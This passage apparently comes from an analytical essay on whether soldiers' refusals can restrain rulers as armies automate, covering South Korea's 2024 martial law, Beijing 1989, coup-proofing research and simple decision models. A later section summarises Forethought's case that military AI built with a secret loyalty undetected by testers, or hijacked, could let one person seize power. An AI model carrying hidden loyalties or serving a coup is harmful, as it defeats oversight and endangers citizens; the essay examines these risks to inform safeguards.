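A less open refusal may have kept more soldiers out. Li Xiaoming, a former officer of the 39th Group Army, said his division's commander pretended he couldn't receive orders by radio and kept his men circling outside the city that night. Li is the only source for this, and the excuse would be harder to use with a more reliable network.

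Xu's refusal failed because China's leaders had other generals and brought in troops from several regions. To see how much replacements matter, suppose a ruler has ten units, each with an independent 30% chance of refusing. If he needs eight of them, three refusals are enough to stop him, and the chance of at least three is about 62%. If he needs only two, stopping him takes nine refusals, which has about a 1 in 7,000 chance. Real units watch one another, so refusals tend to come together and the real chance of nine would be higher, but finding two willing units would still be much easier than finding eight.

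Finding willing units also takes time. Yoon had only 155 minutes between declaring martial law and the National Assembly's vote to lift it. China's leaders in 1989 had two weeks after the first advance failed, and no parliamentary vote was about to end martial law.

China imprisoned Xu for refusing an order, while South Korea sentenced Kim Hyun-tae to prison for carrying one out. An officer given such an order has to guess at the time which choice the courts will later punish, and that depends largely on who wins.

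### What studies of defection find

The best-known statistical study is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. It covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Non-violent campaigns were much more likely to succeed when the security forces defected, meaning that large numbers of soldiers or police stopped carrying out orders.

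Some of that link probably runs the other way, because soldiers abandon a ruler who is already losing. This alone can produce an impressive correlation. Imagine 100 campaigns, of which 50 succeed, and suppose defection has no effect whatever. Soldiers change sides at the last moment in 60% of the successful campaigns and in 10% of the failures:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
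| Soldiers defected | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| Soldiers stayed loyal | 20 | 45 | 31% |

In these totals, campaigns with defections succeeded nearly three times as often as those without, but defection may not account for the whole difference. A huge crowd, for example, may both frighten a government into concessions and make soldiers unwilling to shoot.

Chenoweth and Orion Lewis later published a version of the data with an entry for each year of each campaign, but the decisive defections often happen within days, so yearly entries often can't show what happened first. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, suggests that better data might not solve the problem. In his account, soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other, so they join whichever side they expect to win. Each unit's choice changes what the others expect, so defection is both a cause and a result of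 the ruler's weakness.

South Korea's record is useful here because it includes the times of events. Colonel Kim first refused 19 minutes after the declaration, when nobody could have known who would win, so he wasn't joining a winner. The soldiers who withdrew after 1:02 a.m., however, could see that Yoon was losing. One night can't settle a question that hundreds of campaigns leave open, and the Assembly's defence lasted hours, while most of those campaigns lasted months or years. Still, that night is fairly good evidence that early refusals can come before a ruler's defeat and contribute to it.

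### Refusing an order and opposing a machine

Every refusal in Seoul worked because Yoon needed the person who refused. A human unit kept as a fallback for an automated force is in a different position:

1. A refusal stops an order only if the ruler can't carry it out without the people who refuse.
2. While the machines work, he can send them instead.
3. He therefore has no need to give the fallback unit the order, and its members have nothing to refuse.
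4. To restrain him, they would have to act without orders, for example by blocking the machines or taking over their control room.
5. That demands much more of them than refusing does.
6. So a unit that would certainly refuse a bad order might still do nothing to stop machines from carrying it out.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise, and both cases support it. Colonel Cho only had to tell his men to wait. He could have claimed confusion afterwards, and he didn't need to know what any other officer was doing. To oppose the special forces, he would have had to cross the bridge, confront armed men and persuade his own soldiers to join what might look like a mutiny. There is no public evidence that any South Korean unit did this. In Beijing, rumours spread in June 1989 that army units were fighting each other, but nobody has substantiated them, and Xu never tried to stop the troops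 who went in. If the force at the Assembly had consisted of ground robots, keeping Colonel Cho's soldiers across the river would have made no difference.

The crowd would probably have achieved less too. Citizens slowed the soldiers partly because the soldiers didn't want to hurt them.

The second premise is the easiest to attack. Today's machines need operators, mechanics and people who approve flights, and any of them could refuse as Colonel Kim did. That is a real check, but it comes from the people who run the machines, so it gives no extra reason to keep a reserve. It also weakens as the machines need fewer people.

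A better reply is that an armed reserve restrains a ruler just by existing. He can't know what several thousand armed people will do if he sends machines against parliament. He may have to keep some machines back to guard the barracks, and his officials may hesitate if they think the reserve could arrest them.

How far this deters him depends on the odds he sees. If he needs the unit's help and thinks there is a 20% chance that it will refuse and bring him down, the gamble is worthwhile for him unless losing would be more than four times as bad as winning would be good (0.8 ÷ 0.2). If he has machines instead, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the unit will intervene and a 25% chance that it will win if it does, his risk falls to 5%, and losing would have to be more than 19 times as bad to deter him (0.95 ÷ 0.05). A ruler who expects to die in prison if he fails may well see losing as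 that bad, so the reply has some force. But if the reserve has rifles and no way to stop a drone, its chance of winning falls from 25% towards zero.

Yoon's case counts a little against deterrence. South Korea had roughly half a million troops in 2024, most of whom had no part in his plan, and he went ahead anyway. But rulers who considered such a plan and decided against it leave no court records, so the failures of deterrence are much easier to find than its successes.

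A ruler who plans to seize power can choose the date, as Yoon did, and would presumably choose a night when his machines were working. Human soldiers held in reserve regain the power to stop him by refusing orders when the machines fail, so this veto would matter mainly if the machines broke down partway through the attempt. A human unit would have a more dependable veto if it did part of the work every day, such as guarding the parliament, because the ruler would have to order it to stand aside before his machines could get in.

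## Would a ruler keep human units he could not fully control?

A ruler with a working automated force would depend on soldiers much less than President Yoon did in South Korea, and would have to decide whether to keep paying them. Political scientists have studied a similar choice for decades.

### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. The ruler can build a strong army and risk a coup, or keep the army weak and risk defeat by a foreign enemy or an uprising. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

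McMahon and Slantchev nevertheless think the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a general who seizes power also takes over the ruler's enemies. In their model, the general decides whether to attempt a coup, and the army then has to fight an outside threat. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its strength divided by the two sides' combined strength. The general values ruling the country at 1 and being dead or in prison at 0.

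Suppose the army has a strength of 4 and the ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds 80% of the time. The general's present position is worth 0.6 to him, and attempting a coup costs him 0.1 whether or not he wins. With these invented numbers, his choice depends on the threat:

| Strength of the threat | Chance that the army defeats it | Value of staying loyal | Value of attempting a coup |
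|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 25% | 0.15 | 0.10 |

When the threat is weak, the general attempts a coup, because he would probably survive to enjoy power. When it is strong, he stays loyal. Let *S* be the army's strength, *T* the threat's, *b* the value of his present position and *k* the cost of an attempt. He stays loyal whenever

*T* ≥ (*S* ÷ *k*) × [*S* ÷ (*S* + 1) − *b* − *k*]

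which gives 4 in the example.

In this model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always avoid a coup, if necessary by giving the army less than it needs to win. Coups happen when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who expects a large threat pays for a large army, and the general turns it against him if the threat proves small. McMahon and Slantchev note that two other studies found coups are less likely during wars and crises. That fits the model, though plotting may also be harder when much of the army is at the front.

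Automation would probably make human officers less cautious about seizing power. If the machines obeyed whoever held power, officers who took over could use them against the next enemy, so an outside threat would do less to keep the officers loyal. The ruler would also have trouble learning how often his machines were likely to fail, because the commander of a human reserve has a reason to exaggerate the danger and the company that sells the machines has a reason to play it down.

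### Coup-proofing and the supply of loyal people

Coup-proofing is what a ruler does to prevent a military coup. Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) studhas it in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Arab states had 55 coup attempts between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. Syria alone had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad then took power and still held it when Quinlivan wrote.

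Quinlivan found five common methods. Rulers gave sensitive posts to people with family, ethnic or religious ties to them, built a second army alongside the regular one, and set several security agencies to watch the army and each other. They also encouraged technical skill in the regular army and funded all of these measures.

These methods made the armies of Iraq and Syria less able to fight. Saddam Hussein lost power to a US-led invasion in 2003, and Asad's son lost it to rebels in 2024, but neither fell to a coup by his own officers. Coup-proofing seems to have protected them from coups while leaving them more exposed to invasion and rebellion.

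McMahon and Slantchev dispute the common explanation that such armies are weak because rulers appoint incompetent officers, finding them easier to trust. In their model, a ruler does better to hire the most competent general available and give him a smaller budget, since competence costs nothing and an incompetent general wastes money. The same logic could favour a small, expert human unit over a large, badly trained one.

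The number of loyal people limits coup-proofing. Quinlivan puts the Alawites, the religious minority to which the Asads belong, at 12% of Syria's population. If every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 joined the security forces, they would number 13.7 per 1,000 Syrians. That is more than the United States' ratio of slightly more than 2 uniformed police officers per 1,000 people, but less than the ratio of as many as 20 per 1,000 that it took to keep order by force in Northern Ireland.

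By the same arithmetic, a group would have to make up about 17.5% of Syria's population to supply 20 men per 1,000. If machines let each man do the work of ten, 1.75% would be enough. Saddam's tribe, at 0.1% of Iraq's population, would still have been far too small, because each man would have had to do the work of more than 140. Automation can therefore end a ruler's dependence on most of the groups he once had to recruit long before he can do without people altogether.

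### What rival forces achieve

Counterbalancing means keeping rival armed organisations so that none can seize power alone. A presidential guard or militarised police force, for example, might report to the ruler separately from the army. De Bruin tested whether this works in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) and later expanded the research into a book. According to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), she used more than 2,200 documents to build a record of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years.

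Counterbalancing made coup attempts less likely to succeed, but it didn't make them less frequent. The odds of an attempt even rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* reports that this effect depended on the type of force:

| New force | Risk of a coup attempt in the following year |
|---|---|
| Popular militia | Higher |
| Intelligence service | Higher |
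| Presidential guard | No statistically significant change |
| Militarised police | No statistically significant change |

Rulers who already fear a coup may be more likely to create a rival force, which could also explain the increase, and De Bruin concedes that her data can't rule this out. A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) who had also studied the question was "unimpressed" with how well counterbalancing prevents coups. The evidence that counterbalancing makes coups fail is more encouraging for rulers. *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a separate study of coups from 1950 to 2017, found that plotters were more likely to succeed if they captured the leader, and that a presidential guard made his capture less likely.

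De Bruin also looked at how rival forces stopped sixteen coup attempts. She found that members of the rival force often resisted because a new regime might demote or disband them. Plotters' trouble coordinating several forces was not the main reason the attempts failed.

Robots don't have careers to protect, so an automated rival force would resist a coup only if its designers had made it loyal to the ruler and the plotters couldn't change that. But soldiers would have much the same reason to resent it as to resent a new militia. The most dangerous time for a ruler may therefore be the changeover, when officers know he is about to replace them and are still strong enough to stop him. To reduce that risk, he could keep them well paid until the machines were ready.

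### Forethought's argument

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI could remove a ruler's dependence on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could do all their jobs might obey one person. He could then seize power without winning anyone's support, break strikes by replacing the strikers, and finally replace the people who had helped him.

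Bou Nassif argues in *Endgames* that an autocracy can't become a democracy while its armed forces remain united and loyal to it. De Bruin told Hamilton College that in the Arab uprisings of 2011, regimes fell where armies defected, but where armies repressed the protesters, regimes survived or the country slid into civil war. If Bou Nassif is right, a reliably loyal machine army would protect a ruler from one of the main ways autocracies end.

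Forethought describes three routes to such power. Officials might openly design military AI to put the head of state's orders first. Someone at an AI company might build in a secret loyalty that testers fail to detect. Or a few people might have sole access to AI so good at hacking, planning or weapons design that nobody else could resist them.

One objection is that this requires much better technology. Forethought agreed in April 2025 that AI was too limited to help much with a coup, but its argument is about systems that surpass top human experts. It adds that a ruler wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Those coups worked, though, because the rest of the army stayed out. If Singh is right that soldiers join whichever side they expect to win, a ruler with a few battalions of robots would still have to convince everyone else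 that he had won.

Forethought also acknowledges that AI won't be blindly loyal to leaders by default, and that there would be pressure to make military systems follow the law. It worries that a crisis could override this. A president who is also commander-in-chief can reasonably ask for systems that obey him, and generals who fear losing a war may not want to spend another year on testing.

A ruler also has reason to distrust the machines, which is probably the best objection to the idea that he would want to depend on them alone. He can't tell by inspecting a system whether it is loyal to him or to the head of the company that built it. Forethought warns that hackers could take over many military systems at once if those systems shared the same flaws. If the ruler had dismissed his soldiers and then lost control of his robots, he would have no one to send against them.

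Even a selfish ruler has a reason to keep human units if they could counter hijacked machines. Riflemen probably couldn't defeat a drone fleet, but engineers with separate radios might shut it down.

### The ruler's calculation

An invented example makes the choice easier to see. Assume that the ruler cares only about staying in power, and that four numbers describe his position:

- ***p*** is the yearly chance that the automated force fails.
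- ***r*** is how much human units then reduce his chance of losing power. If they cut it from 80% to 30%, *r* is 0.5.
- ***q*** is the yearly chance that those units oust him.
- ***c*** is their yearly cost, as a share of what holding power is worth to him.

The units reduce his yearly chance of losing power by *p* × *r* and increase it by *q*. He keeps them if the benefit exceeds the added risk and the cost:

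*pr* > *q* + *c*

Let *r* be 0.5, *q* 0.5% and *c* 0.3%. The decision then depends on how reliable the machines are:

| | Machines fail with a 2% yearly chance | Machines fail with a 0.5% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit (*pr*) | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| Risk and cost (*q* + *c*) | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Decision | Keep the units | Disband them |

He is indifferent between keeping and disbanding the units when *p* is 1.6%, or one failure every 62.5 years. Making the machines more reliable could therefore lead him to disband the units, even if the units had not changed.

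The benefit also depends on whether the units would fight for him. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can betray a dictator without attempting a coup if it declines to defend him against an uprising. A competent army often survives a change of regime, so its officers may have little to gain from saving him. If *r* fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the benefit at a 2% failure rate would be only 0.6%, and he would disband the units. A unit willing to refuse him raises *q* and lowers *r*, which gives him two reasons not to keep it.

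Human units have the best chance of ousting a ruler when his machines are down, so *q* depends on *p*, though the example treats them as separate. If the units can oust him only during a breakdown, a *p* of 2% a year and a *q* of 0.5% mean that they do so in a quarter of breakdowns. If *p* falls to 0.5%, *q* falls to 0.125% and *q* + *c* to 0.425%. This is still more than the benefit of 0.25%, so he disbands them, but now mainly because of their cost. If they cost only 0.1%, he would keep them.

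The possibility of hijacking strengthens the case for keeping human units. If the yearly chance of a breakdown is 0.5% and that of a hostile takeover of the machines is 1.5%, *p* is back to 2%. But human units would probably do less well against hijacked machines than against people in the street, so *r* would be lower.

Nobody knows the real values, and few rulers would work them out. The formula mainly helps show that the ruler's interests differ from the country's. He counts every way of losing power as a loss, including a unit's refusal to help him arrest the opposition. Citizens might consider that refusal the best reason to keep the unit. A ruler facing no political limits would therefore disband some units that the country would be better off keeping, even before officials cut them to save money because they were rarely needed.

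### Keeping the insurance without the restraint

The ruler doesn't have to choose between a large independent army and no soldiers at all. He could keep units that would help him in a breakdown but are less able or less willing to stop him:

| Option | What it still offers in a breakdown | Why it restrains him less |
|---|---|---|
| A small unit | Enough people to hold a palace or a command post | It's too weak to oust him, and easy to replace |
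| A privileged unit | Fighters who would lose a great deal if he fell | Its members have a strong reason to obey unlawful orders |
| A foreign unit | Soldiers who belong to no local faction | They have few ties to the people they may have to shoot |
| Several rival units | A good chance that at least one fights for him | One unit can do what another refuses to do |
| Troops whose ammunition and transport he controls | Trained people whom he can arm when he needs them | They can refuse an order but can't easily act against him |

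A small, privileged guard would appeal to the ruler most. Suppose it protects him less than the larger force, with an *r* of 0.3, but has only a 0.05% yearly chance of ousting him and costs 0.05%. If the machines have a 0.5% chance of failing, the guard's benefit is 0.15% and its combined risk and cost are 0.10%, so he keeps it after disbanding the larger force. At a 2% failure rate both are worth keeping, but the guard gives him a net gain of 0.5 percentage points and the larger force only 0.2. In this example, as the machines became more reliable, he would disband the larger force, which restrains him, long before he gave up the guard's protection against machine failure.

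Privilege seems to secure loyalty fairly well. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler prefers generals from groups that benefit from his rule, because they have less to gain from a coup. Yoon's presidential guards blocked his arrest after many other South Korean soldiers and officials had held back. But a guard that can protect a palace may be unable to run a border or police a large city, so it would protect the ruler much better than the country if the automated forces failed.

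Foreign soldiers are a less certain choice because, although they have weaker ties to the public, their loyalty may last only as long as their pay. McMahon and Slantchev open with Machiavelli's warning that a skilled mercenary captain pursues his own greatness and an unskilled one loses the war.

A ruler could easily control the ammunition, but would have to issue it in time. This can go wrong, as it did on 7 October 2023 for villagers near Gaza whose rifles were in a locked armoury.

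A ruler could instead share power with his commanders. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that regimes founded by rebels last a long time because the leader shares power with the officers who fought beside him. These officers have less reason to oust him but can still refuse him. The arrangement grows out of a long war, in which the leader and his commanders learn to trust each other and he has to give them real authority. A leader who had won with drones would have fewer such commanders to share power with.

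### What constitutional states can do

In a constitutional state, the head of government doesn't decide alone whether to keep human units. Parliament controls the money and courts can enforce the law, so the country can keep these units even if its leader would prefer to do without them. There are at least five ways to do this, and each has weaknesses.

**Divided command.** Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officers, or need approval from several senior officials, with a possible veto for judges. More approvals make abuse harder, but they also make it easier for an enemy to paralyse the force. Suppose that each official is reachable 95% of the time and has a 20% chance of approving an unlawful order, all independently:

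| Approvals needed | Enough officials are reachable | Enough would approve an unlawful order |
|---|---|---|
| One official, with no others | 95% | 20% |
| Any two of three | 99.3% | 10.4% |
| All three | 85.7% | 0.8% |

Any two of three does better than a single official in both columns. It would do much worse if the president had appointed all three for their loyalty, because their decisions would no longer be independent.

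**Reserves under regional governments.** The US National Guard answers to state governors unless the president calls it into federal service. A regional force has its own commanders and budget, so one dismissal at the top doesn't remove all its leaders. Its weakness is that the president can take it over, as President Trump did with California's Guard in June 2025 against the governor's wishes. The protection would be stronger if a takeover required the consent of a court or legislature, at least for operations inside the country.

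**Conscription.** Quinlivan notes that a state needing a large field army has to recruit from virtually every community. Soldiers drawn from the whole population are harder to turn against any part of it. Automation removes the need for so many soldiers, but a law could keep conscription going. The law would have to give conscripts real work, because people who spent their year of service cleaning barracks could neither take over from failed automated units nor act as a check on the ruler. Conscription is also a heavy burden on people who haven't chosen to serve.

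**A legal minimum of human staff.** Parliament could set a minimum number of people for particular tasks. The US bill to protect the Army Reserve's helicopter brigades would do something similar on a small scale by denying money to close them. A better law would name the jobs people must do, such as guarding parliament or approving flights over the capital, and require regular tests without the machines, because a government could easily meet a simple headcount with clerks or unpractised soldiers.

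**AI that refuses unlawful orders.** Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to take part in a coup. It also proposes having independent auditors search for secret loyalties and using several AI suppliers for military systems. It concedes the rules would be hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a parliament may each claim the law is on their side, and officers may not trust software to decide between them. According to Forethought, existing military AI only followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for obeying the law.

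Machines that refuse would probably all refuse together. The earlier example of ten human units, each with an independent 30% chance of refusing, shows how this changes the odds. If ten robot units run on the same model, either all of them refuse or none do:

| What the ruler needs | Ten independent human units stop him | Ten robot units with one model stop him |
|---|---|---|
| Eight willing units | 62% | 30% |
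| Two willing units | About 0.014% | 30% |

A shared model is therefore a weaker check on a ruler who needs most of his forces and a far stronger one on a ruler who needs only a few. But he would have to corrupt only one model to remove that check. With several suppliers he would have to corrupt more, unless any one supplier's machines were enough to seize power, in which case he could use whichever ones obeyed.

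### When a fallback helps the wrong order

A human reserve can even undo the protection that law-abiding machines provide. Suppose that the machines have a 70% chance of refusing an unlawful order and a human unit has an independent 30% chance:

| Who can carry out the order | Chance that refusal stops it |
|---|---|
| The machines alone | 70% |
| The human unit alone | 30% |
| Either the machines or the human unit | 21% |
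| Only the machines and the human unit together | 79% |

If human units and automated forces can each do the job alone, a ruler can try one when the other refuses. This makes a reserve useful when one force breaks down, but just as useful for a coup. Requiring both forces to take part restrains the ruler most, but then a failure of either also stops a lawful order.

A constitutional state could use different rules for different tasks. On the border, people should be able to take over when the machines fail. For entering parliament, arresting legislators or using force against a large demonstration, the law could require both people and machines. A president might try to get around this by calling the opposition a foreign threat, so somebody else would have to decide which rule applied.

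### Coups and civil war

Human units could also stage a coup. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge, and most successful coups against authoritarian rulers bring another authoritarian ruler to power. An independent force that a country keeps as a check on its president may seize power itself. Full automation would remove the risk of a coup by ordinary soldiers, but it would give far more power to whoever controlled the machines.

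This objection is strongest in countries with a recent history of coups. Forethought notes that mature democracies rarely have coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. De Bruin's findings come from countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States, and they concern traditional military coups, not a president who tries to keep power illegally. The findings are a good reason for a fragile state to hesitate before creating a new armed force, but they are less relevant to whether an established democracy should keep soldiers it already has.

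Splitting human forces among several commanders makes a coup less likely to succeed but can make a failed one much bloodier. De Bruin found that an armed rival force raises the risk that a coup attempt grows into a civil war. She compares a bloodless 1963 coup attempt in the Dominican Republic with one in 1965 that escalated. Reserves under regional governments would be particularly risky, because a political split between regions could become a split between armies.

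Parallel forces can also outlast the ruler who created them. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes a group of Arab countries whose governments spent decades balancing the regular army with other armed organisations. By 2018 these states had competing forces, some with foreign backers, and their sovereignty was "both constrained and constantly contested".

The risk of civil war is a reason to give human units control over something the machines need, rather than weapons to fight the machines. People who load the ammunition, or hold one of the keys that unlock it, can stop the machines by staying at home. They don't have to win a battle to do this, and they would find it hard to seize power themselves. But an enemy who killed them or cut them off would also stop the machines, so this arrangement would need its own fallback.
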